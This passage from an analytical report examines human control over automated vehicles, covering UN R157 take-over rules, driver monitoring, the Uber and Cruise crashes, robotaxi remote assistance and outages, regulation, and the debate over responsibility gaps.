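The lane-keeping systems that UN Regulation No. 157 covers are the main example of Level 3. The original version took effect in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h, according to the page *UN R157* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. In June 2022, governments adopted a proposal to raise the limit to 130 km/h. The amended *UN Regulation No. 157*, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) published, took effect in January 2023.

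When the system reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle, it issues a take-over request and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing the car to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but may start at once after a severe failure. The car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

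| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in 3 seconds, about the mean take-over time | 50 m | 108 m |
| Distance in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Distance in 20 seconds | 333 m | 722 m |
| Distance in 10 seconds, then stopping at 4 metres per second squared | 201 m | 524 m |

Ten seconds is a reasonable minimum warning for a driver who is asked to take over. One earlier review considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another found ten adequate. Ten seconds should be enough for most drivers to take the wheel and work out where the other cars are, but perhaps not to judge how fast those cars are moving.

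A car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Many car sensors would not detect an obstacle that far away, so a car with such sensors cannot give the driver ten seconds' notice of one. It can give notice of the end of the motorway or of worsening rain. The regulation requires the system to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, so the system does not rely on the driver for split-second decisions.

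UNECE explains that the car's own screens must stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the car asks the driver to take over. But the car can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand, which the take-over studies suggest is a worse distraction than the screens.

### Why people stop watching

Driver assistance depends on the driver's continuous attention, which people are bad at sustaining when little happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. The task was easy, but after about half an hour they missed noticeably more of them.

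In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make this problem worse, using examples mainly from industrial plants. Because designers consider people unreliable, they automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operators get less practice, so their skills fade, yet they have to step in when something unusual happens and the job is hardest. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because it is faster or better than a person, the person cannot check those decisions in real time.

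The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviews later research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers call insufficient monitoring of an automated system "automation complacency", and have found it among air traffic controllers, pilots and ships' crews. They have also found that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail.

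The effect on safety depends on two numbers:

uncorrected mistakes per hour = mistakes per hour × share that the driver misses.

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 hours and its drivers miss 5% of these mistakes, so one goes uncorrected every 2,000 hours. A better car makes one every 1,000 hours, but its drivers have relaxed and miss 40%, so one goes uncorrected every 2,500 hours. The software is ten times as reliable, but the driver and car together go only 25% longer between uncorrected mistakes. These numbers are invented, and a large enough improvement in the software would outweigh any loss of attention. But they show why a manufacturer can't assume that, as the software improves, drivers will keep catching the same share of its mistakes.

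### What driver monitoring measures

Manufacturers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. The simplest systems measure force on the steering wheel, which shows that something is turning the wheel but not where the driver is looking. Some drivers have fooled these systems by hanging a weight on the wheel. Cameras can follow the driver's head, eyes and eyelids to detect a driver who is looking down or falling asleep. But a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

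What the system should detect depends on the driver's job. Under Regulation No. 157, a Level 3 car checks only that the driver is available to take over, based on at least two signs within the past 30 seconds, such as a blink or a deliberate head movement. A driver watching a film could pass this test, as the rules intend. A car with driver assistance has to check that the driver is paying attention to the road, which is much harder to measure.

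Warnings change drivers' behaviour. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove Teslas with driver assistance for about 12,000 miles. As the weeks passed, they responded sooner to reminders to pay attention, so the car escalated its warnings much less often. However, some learned to nudge the wheel and then return to what they were doing. Monitoring probably helps most when it measures gaze and has consequences that a driver can't avoid with a nudge, such as being locked out of the system.

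A warning may also come too late. EU rules on distraction warnings allow a driver travelling at 50 km/h or more to look down for 3.5 seconds before the car must warn them. At 130 km/h, the car covers 126 metres in that time.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the system to drive the whole route, but a test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if it failed. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced Vasquez.

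| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | 71 km/h | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | 71 km/h | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | 72 km/h | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other", and did not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 2.6 seconds | 72 km/h | The software classified her as a bicycle |
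| 1.5 seconds | 70 km/h | The software classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | 70 km/h | The software predicted a collision but suppressed braking for one second |
| About 1 second | 69 km/h | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | 65 km/h | The suppression ended, an alert sounded, and the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 seconds | 63 km/h | Vasquez began to steer |

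Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software kept reclassifying Herzberg, and each time it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not provided for pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing. Others at Uber knew about this danger. Operators routinely met such pedestrians, and they trained with motorised dummies that simulated them. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

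### One second without braking

Uber deliberately suppressed braking because the software often detected dangers that did not exist, and engineers did not want the car to brake violently for them. They defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt increase in braking. In an emergency, the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over.

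After the second had passed, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually, even when hard braking could have made the crash less deadly.

The car travelled about 19 metres during the suppression. If, 1.2 seconds before impact, it had immediately begun decelerating at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 km/h instead of 63. This is a best case, because brakes need time to build up force and Uber's limits slowed that build-up.

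The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but independent track tests also found that the system could avoid such a crash or greatly reduce the speed.

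### The operator and the company

Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. According to the NTSB, she had put her phone there. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. Phone records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

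An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. A surprised driver typically needs 1 to 1.5 seconds, so a person had a short but realistic chance to correct the machine.

Investigators called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This seems only partly right, since streaming a programme is a choice, whereas the people in Mackworth's experiment were trying to stay attentive. The crash is therefore weak evidence about how well a conscientious supervisor would have done, but much stronger evidence that Uber relied on Vasquez's attention without making sure that she was watching the road.

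Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. It also left nobody else in the car who might notice a hazard or object to the operator using a phone. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

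The self-driving division had no safety department. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, without any experience in the field. The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak state supervision of testing.

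After the crash, Uber went back to using two operators, added a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and stopped its software from suppressing braking. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. These changes suggest that the company could have relied less on one person's attention before the crash.

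The car failed the tracking condition because the most important reason to brake, a person in the road, had almost no effect on its speed. Whether the tracing condition was met is less clear. Vasquez had the training to understand the system's limits and knew that her job was to take over. But other people had designed the suppression, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second operator, and they also had reason to know what might follow.

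### Who the courts punished

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber as a corporation but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, a felony. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

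The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging app on another phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They argued that Uber should share the blame because putting her in the car without a second employee would eventually lead to a crash.

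Vasquez had the time and authority to stop the car, and her distraction was serious enough to justify holding her responsible. But her responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's. She was the only person convicted, although her attention was the last safeguard and Uber had weakened or removed the others.

### Do drivers have control, and do they feel it?

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology tried to measure meaningful human control while people drive. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, they put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a virtual-reality driving simulator. The car kept a steady 50 km/h on a country road and repeatedly overtook slower traffic, while participants controlled only the steering.

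Each person drove once manually and eight times with automation, four times in each of two modes. In "haptic shared control", the person and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel, so the driver could continually feel and correct what the car was doing. In "traded control", the automation stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel with enough force, and gradually resumed about a second after the driver stopped. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider, and the participant had to prevent the collision.

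With shared control, people reacted faster, used less force and kept a larger time margin for safety. They also tended to report more control, a better understanding of the car and a stronger sense of working with it, although the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes and did not clearly differ. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that they needed to intervene, which may have made them feel responsible however easy the car made it to do so.

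The drivers' feelings were a poor guide to their behaviour. George and colleagues tested 15 predicted links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings of the experience, and confirmed only one, which was that drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the automation pushed against each other. The car was following a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, so it had no understanding of any of the drivers. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who reacted more slowly felt more in control.

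With only 24 participants, mostly from a university, the study could easily have missed weaker links. It also can't show how well people supervise a reliable car. Every run lasted less than two minutes and the automation failed each time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A more realistic test would have them drive for hours, perhaps over several weeks, with a single unexpected failure.

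Interviews with people who use driver assistance on real roads suggest a similar gap between how drivers feel and how much control they have. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 people testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which drivers must supervise. The researchers looked for comments about safety or trust and checked whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

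In all 37 comments about feeling unsafe, it had not, but the same was true of 13 of the 54 comments about feeling safe. One driver felt safe despite sudden braking because they kept a foot near the accelerator to override it. Another praised the car for choosing a lane that only later turned out to be faster. Only the first driver's confidence is a sign of control, because it rested on an ability to intervene rather than a belief that the car would choose better. The researchers recruited the drivers through social media, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented.

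The interviews measured tracking narrowly, by whether the car carried out the manoeuvre that the driver expected. In Veluwenkamp's distinction, such expectations are closer to motivating reasons than to normative ones. A car that stays within the speed limit when its driver expects it to go faster may fail this measure and still respond to the better reason.

### How much a supervising driver controls

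A supervising driver who is watching the road can control dangers that take a few seconds to develop, but some develop faster. Suppose a car has 0.8 metres between each side and the lane line, and the driver assistance steers it sideways at one metre per second. At 130 km/h, an error of less than two degrees in the car's direction is enough to cause this. The car crosses the line in 0.8 seconds, before a surprised driver would normally respond. Having hands on the wheel may shorten the response, which is one advantage of the shared steering in the Delft experiment.

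A useful rule is that a person's ability should be at least as great as their authority, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility. The driver of a car with driver assistance has the authority to overrule it at any moment. Their ability to do so in time depends on how fast the failure happens, how easily they can override the steering, and how long they have been watching the car drive without error. A law or manual that makes the driver responsible for every failure does not account for this variation.

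This is a reason to assess each person's control separately. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a method for scoring how far each person connected to an automated car can exert meaningful control over it. For driver assistance, the score should credit the driver with correcting slow, visible mistakes. The manufacturer has most of the control over fast mistakes, because it can limit how sharply the car steers, keep emergency braking active and switch the system off for drivers who do not watch the road.

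At Level 3, drivers decide when to start the system and how to respond to a request to take over, but they do not control the manoeuvres the car makes while it drives and they read. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for those manoeuvres merely because they were behind the wheel. The car must also be able to stop if a driver never responds, for example because they have fainted. A car that can do this more safely depends less on having a driver.

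## Driverless cars and their remote staff

A Level 4 taxi has no driver to fall back on. If it can't continue by itself, it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, send a request for help to people in an office, or do both. People still make many decisions about the car, but almost all of them are outside it.

### Advising a car and driving it

In remote assistance, staff advise a car that controls its own steering and braking. In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link, so the connection must be fast and unbroken. A car that is only waiting for advice can keep driving or pull over if the connection fails.

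In February 2026, the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies whether their remote staff could drive the vehicles or only advise them. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can give information or advice but cannot drive a lorry. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox gave much the same answer. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, said it had never used remote driving. It does have a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at about 3 km/h, but said it had used this only in training.

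Tesla is the exception, though its letter describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position. Staff can take over only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can drive it at no more than 16 km/h. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, a remote operator in Austin still drove a robotaxi up a kerb and into a metal fence in July 2025, and a second crash followed in January 2026. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a third crash, in May, when a car hit a tree stump while a remote operator was getting it out of a dead-end road. The crash rate is hard to estimate because Tesla does not publish how often its staff drive remotely, but the three crashes suggest that a low speed limit is not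 enough to make remote driving safe.

### How a request works

Suppose a delivery lorry blocks a street, and the only way around it crosses a solid line.

1. The car detects the blockage, slows down or stops, and sends a request with its camera images and perhaps a proposed path.
2. Software passes the request to a free member of staff who has trained for that kind of question.
3. That person looks at the scene and answers yes or no, approves the car's path, or suggests another.
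4. The car compares the answer with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.

In one example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo says the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars usually resolve the question before anyone answers. The cars may also send a request when they could safely continue, so a request does not always mean that a car is stuck.

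Remote staff are in the loop for the questions that cars send them, but Waymo's staff are not on the loop, because they do not watch the cars between requests. This avoids having to keep people attentive for hours while nothing happens, but it also means that the software decides when to involve a person. If the software misjudges a situation with high confidence, it sends no request, and nobody has a chance to correct it.

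### How many staff, how often and how fast

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the staff worked in the Philippines.

None of the seven companies would say how often its cars need remote help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The senator's original letter cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 "disengagements" of its software in more than 600,000 miles driven in 2020. The two figures may cover different events, and both are too old to describe today's cars.

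Waymo's own figures set an upper limit on how often remote staff can answer its cars. The cars drove about four million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer takes a staff member 30 seconds, which is only an assumption, 70 people can give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The true rate must be lower, because staff also have other tasks and need spare capacity, but these figures don't show how much lower.

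Markey's office treats the frequency of requests as a measure of how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replied in its letter that the raw number is a poor measure of its software, because requests per mile keep falling and the cars resolve the vast majority of them before anyone answers. Both points are fair, but Waymo could support them by publishing the trend and the share of requests that staff answer. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, after it improved how its cars change lanes.

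The table below combines the companies' letters with answers they gave the senator's office in February and March 2026. The delay is a message's one-way travel time and excludes the time a person needs to answer.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it |
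| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds for American offices, 250 for those abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

### Why remote staff cannot prevent a sudden collision

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car at 50 km/h while a remote driver is watching. The image takes 0.15 seconds to arrive, the surprised driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, and the command takes another 0.15 seconds to return. The car travels 25 metres before it starts to brake, four metres more than with an equally surprised driver on board. A connection with no delay would save only those four metres, because most of the delay is the driver's reaction time.

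A remote assistant is slower still, because they are not watching and have no brake pedal. If a request takes five seconds, a car travelling at about 50 km/h covers 69 metres before the answer arrives. Waymo says requests are not meant for avoiding collisions, so its software has to do that alone.

Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation. This is true of remote driving, and the office's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make it dangerous. With remote assistance, the risk is instead that the scene changes before the answer arrives or that the answer is wrong.

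The NTSB is investigating two incidents that show what remote staff can do well and badly. In one, in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 27 km/h braked but still hit a child on the way to school, who reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The assistant could not have braked in time but was well placed to call for help.

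On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent staff a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB found that an assistant in Michigan answered "No". The car then illegally passed the bus, which still had its stop arms out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and no crash occurred.

All the companies told the senator that their cars would reject dangerous advice. But a car can do this only if its software recognises the danger. In Austin, the car requested help because its software could not settle the question, so the software had little basis for overruling the answer. Markey's office suggested that the assistant might have lacked an American driving licence or seen outdated images. The assistant worked in Michigan, so the use of staff abroad does not explain this mistake. A better safeguard would be for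 Waymo to require a second person to confirm a "No", because waiting unnecessarily behind a bus delays the car by a minute, while passing it could kill a child.

### The Cruise crash, October 2023

A minimal risk manoeuvre can itself do harm. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the "minimal risk condition" it is meant to reach is only a stable stop, which does not necessarily minimise risk. His reconstruction of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 draws on investigation reports that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had commissioned.

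| Time from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 seconds before | A pedestrian crossed the Cruise car's lane against the signal. The software predicted that she would be gone in time, and the car sped up from 9 to 22 km/h |
| 2.9 seconds before | A human driver in the next lane hit her |
| 0.78 seconds before | She entered the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| 0.25 seconds before | The software sent commands to brake and steer |
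| 0 seconds | The car hit her at 30 km/h, then ran over her |
| 1.78 seconds after | The car stopped |
| 1.83 seconds after | The car started to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car |
| 8.8 seconds after | The car stopped for good, after dragging her about six metres |

The technical investigation found that the car would have missed her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane, although Cruise said in a statement that the car "unavoidably" struck her. The distances are consistent with the finding, since a car at 30 km/h needs about 6.6 metres to stop if it reacts in 0.2 seconds. Almost no human driver could have reacted that fast, but fast reactions are supposed to be one of the main advantages of automated cars.

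The second decision, to pull out of traffic, did not need to be fast, but the car waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping before it moved again. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to respond to those by pulling out of traffic. By the time the remote staff connected, the car was already dragging the woman. It stopped early because a wheel was slipping against her body, which triggered a fault mode. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

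Koopman suggests that the designers may have wanted to keep stranded cars from blocking traffic, for which Cruise had faced heavy criticism. That is a legitimate reason to move the car, but the possibility of a person underneath is a much stronger reason to keep it still, and the software did not respond to that possibility. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. This is probably the best use of a human in the loop for such a fast machine, because a few more seconds usually do little harm once the car has stopped.

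The industry has not fully adopted this advice. Waymo told Markey that its staff receive an alert about 100 milliseconds after a collision, but that the car will pull over with or without their confirmation. In Santa Monica, the car did stay in its lane until an assistant gave it directions, which was safer than moving first.

People at Cruise also failed at tasks they had time for. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise briefed regulators and reporters the next day, but the company did not volunteer that information. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

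### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind.

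A queue like this can build up quickly. Suppose 70 people each take 30 seconds per answer, so together they answer 140 requests a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. At 200, the queue grows by 60 every minute, so after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach anyone. These numbers are invented, but they show why a system that normally works well can fail suddenly when many cars meet the same problem.

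Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some stopped more than once. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and a car also obstructed firefighters on their way to the substation fire.

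The city's emergency staff could not easily reach Waymo either. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor had to contact the company's executives directly. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had the whole fleet pull over, then brought the cars back to their depots in groups.

The fleet-wide stop was the remote staff's most powerful tool, and they could have used it earlier. Waymo said it had wanted to get passengers to their destinations and that the electricity company's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic. Keeping the cars running was reasonable for the first hour or so, but a poor decision once cars were blocking junctions faster than staff could help them. With a rule set in advance, such as suspending new trips when the average wait passes one minute, staff would have relied less on judgement during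 the emergency.

Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. A post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that staff may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate case. Someone therefore has to be responsible for all the robotaxis on a blocked street.

Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, but it also leaves more decisions to the software. Designers have to set the threshold at which a car requests help, and a setting that suits an ordinary day can be wrong in a crisis. Cruise's car moved without waiting for a person when it should have waited, whereas Waymo's cars requested help so often that people could not keep up.

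Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman's view that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. This seems a modest demand in San Francisco, especially since an earthquake could also damage the mobile networks that connect the cars to their remote staff.

### The Wuhan stoppage, March 2026

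On the evening of 31 March 2026, a similar failure with a different cause stopped robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars stopped. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, that some passengers got out in traffic, and that there were minor collisions. Police reported no injuries.

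One passenger said he spent nearly two hours in a car on an expressway while large lorries sped past on both sides. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, he said the car's emergency call system was useless because it kept hanging up. He eventually reached customer service through another number.

Stopping may be right for one faulty car on a quiet street, but when 100 cars stop at once, some of them on an expressway, they create new dangers and more calls than the staff can answer. Designers therefore need to assess how a minimal risk manoeuvre affects the fleet as well as the single car. China's regulators responded by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

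### Which people the law requires

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires every driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a human who can switch the car off while it is operating and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously and may be responsible for several cars. If the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a way out, which gives the supervisor time to assess the proposal. The supervisor must also contact the passengers when the car stops in this way.

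The German rule helps meet the tracing condition because it identifies a supervisor who has to understand the car and knows their duties. However, the supervisor did not design the software and cannot correct its split-second decisions, so it would be a mistake to hold them answerable for everything the car does.

California's newer rules focus on how quickly a company must respond to officials. A state law, AB 1777, requires companies to staff an emergency line and give officers beside a car a way to speak to someone at the company. Most of the law's requirements took effect in July 2026. When officials electronically close off an emergency scene, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. Police can also give the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. At the city's hearing on the power cut, Supervisor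 Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30 seconds the rules allow for a response with the 50 minutes one official had spent on hold.

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that companies need a licence and an emergency response plan, and that the state will oversee fleets more closely. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company decides how many staff it needs and how much delay is acceptable.

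In January 2026, United Nations experts approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which would also cover cars with no driver. The draft requires manufacturers to have a system for managing safety, to present a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough, and to monitor and report how it performs on the road. Most of these duties apply before the car is sold and throughout its use, which suits a car whose individual decisions nobody can approve.

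### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

American regulators have begun to remove the requirement for manual controls. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, cleared Zoox to charge for rides in a car with no steering wheel and four seats that face each other, once the company has state and local approval. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) adds that NHTSA had proposed in June to allow robotaxis without brake pedals but had not yet made a final decision.

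NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argued that regulators wrote the old rules assuming that every car had a human driver. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that Zoox had offered promises but no data to show that its cars were safe. The two arguments are compatible. A steering wheel adds little safety if nobody in the car is supposed to use it, but without one, evidence about the software matters more.

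Manual controls are also useful after a car has stopped. In San Francisco, people had to retrieve stranded cars by hand, and a firefighter can't drive a car out of the way if it has no steering wheel. A company that removes these controls should therefore have to provide another way to move the car, one that works even when its staff are busy or the network is down.

### How the operating company exercises control

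Control over a driverless car has largely moved from the driver to the company that operates it. A passenger chooses the destination and can ask to stop, but cannot control how the car drives. The company decides where its cars may go, when they should signal remote staff for help, how many staff are available to respond, and when to take the fleet off the road. It can also change the driving software in every car.

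Waymo's difficulties on freeways in November 2026 illustrate most of these powers. The company offered freeway service in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). After repeated incidents in construction zones, California called the driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it. Waymo then paused freeway rides throughout the country (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), which shrank the whole fleet's operational design domain within days.

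Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its cars. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the reasons were that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo could make the changes with a software update, without sending the cars to a garage, according to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. No authority could correct 4,488 human drivers so quickly. But an update can also spread a new mistake to every car at once, so the company needs to test it first and be able to reverse it.

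Hand signals pose a tracking problem. A police officer's raised hand gives every driver nearby a strong reason to stop, even if the light is green. When a driverless car does not respond, the officer loses a form of control over traffic that people have long taken for granted, and a remote assistant can restore it only if the car sends a request for help.

The company can therefore correct a mistake that its cars keep making, if someone notices it, but it has little control over the first instance, which it usually learns about afterwards. Whether this is meaningful human control depends on how well the people who set the limits understand them and how soon they act on warnings. Outsiders can only partly judge this while companies withhold how often their cars ask for help. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it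 would have enough staff to respond faster in the next emergency.

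## Who can be held responsible

After a crash or a trading disaster, investigators can usually find people who contributed to it, but deciding whether any of them deserves blame is harder. Some philosophers argue that sometimes nobody does. They use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an automated system causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible.

### The argument for a gap

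The maker or operator of a machine has traditionally been held responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that this is unfair if the machine keeps learning, because they cannot in principle predict its behaviour. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a similar problem because nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose a wrong target. The officer who sends it cannot control which target it chooses. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, since fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

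Applied to fast machines, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control the individual decisions of a machine that learns or that acts in a split second.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm that those decisions cause.

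People can't intervene while a very fast program makes a decision, but they may still be able to predict what it will do. For example, a program that buys whenever a share is a penny too cheap is predictable even at three microseconds per order. Learning makes a machine's behavior harder to predict, even if the machine is slow enough for people to stop it easily. Responsibility is hardest to assign when a fast program has learned its strategy, because its decisions are both hard to predict and too quick to stop.

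People can foresee harm in general without being able to predict individual decisions, so the argument does not show that nobody had enough foresight or control to be blamed. The owner of an aggressive dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but people still blame the owner for letting it off the lead. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) makes a similar point about managers. If a manager puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, the manager can be to blame for a crash, because they "could and should have known better".

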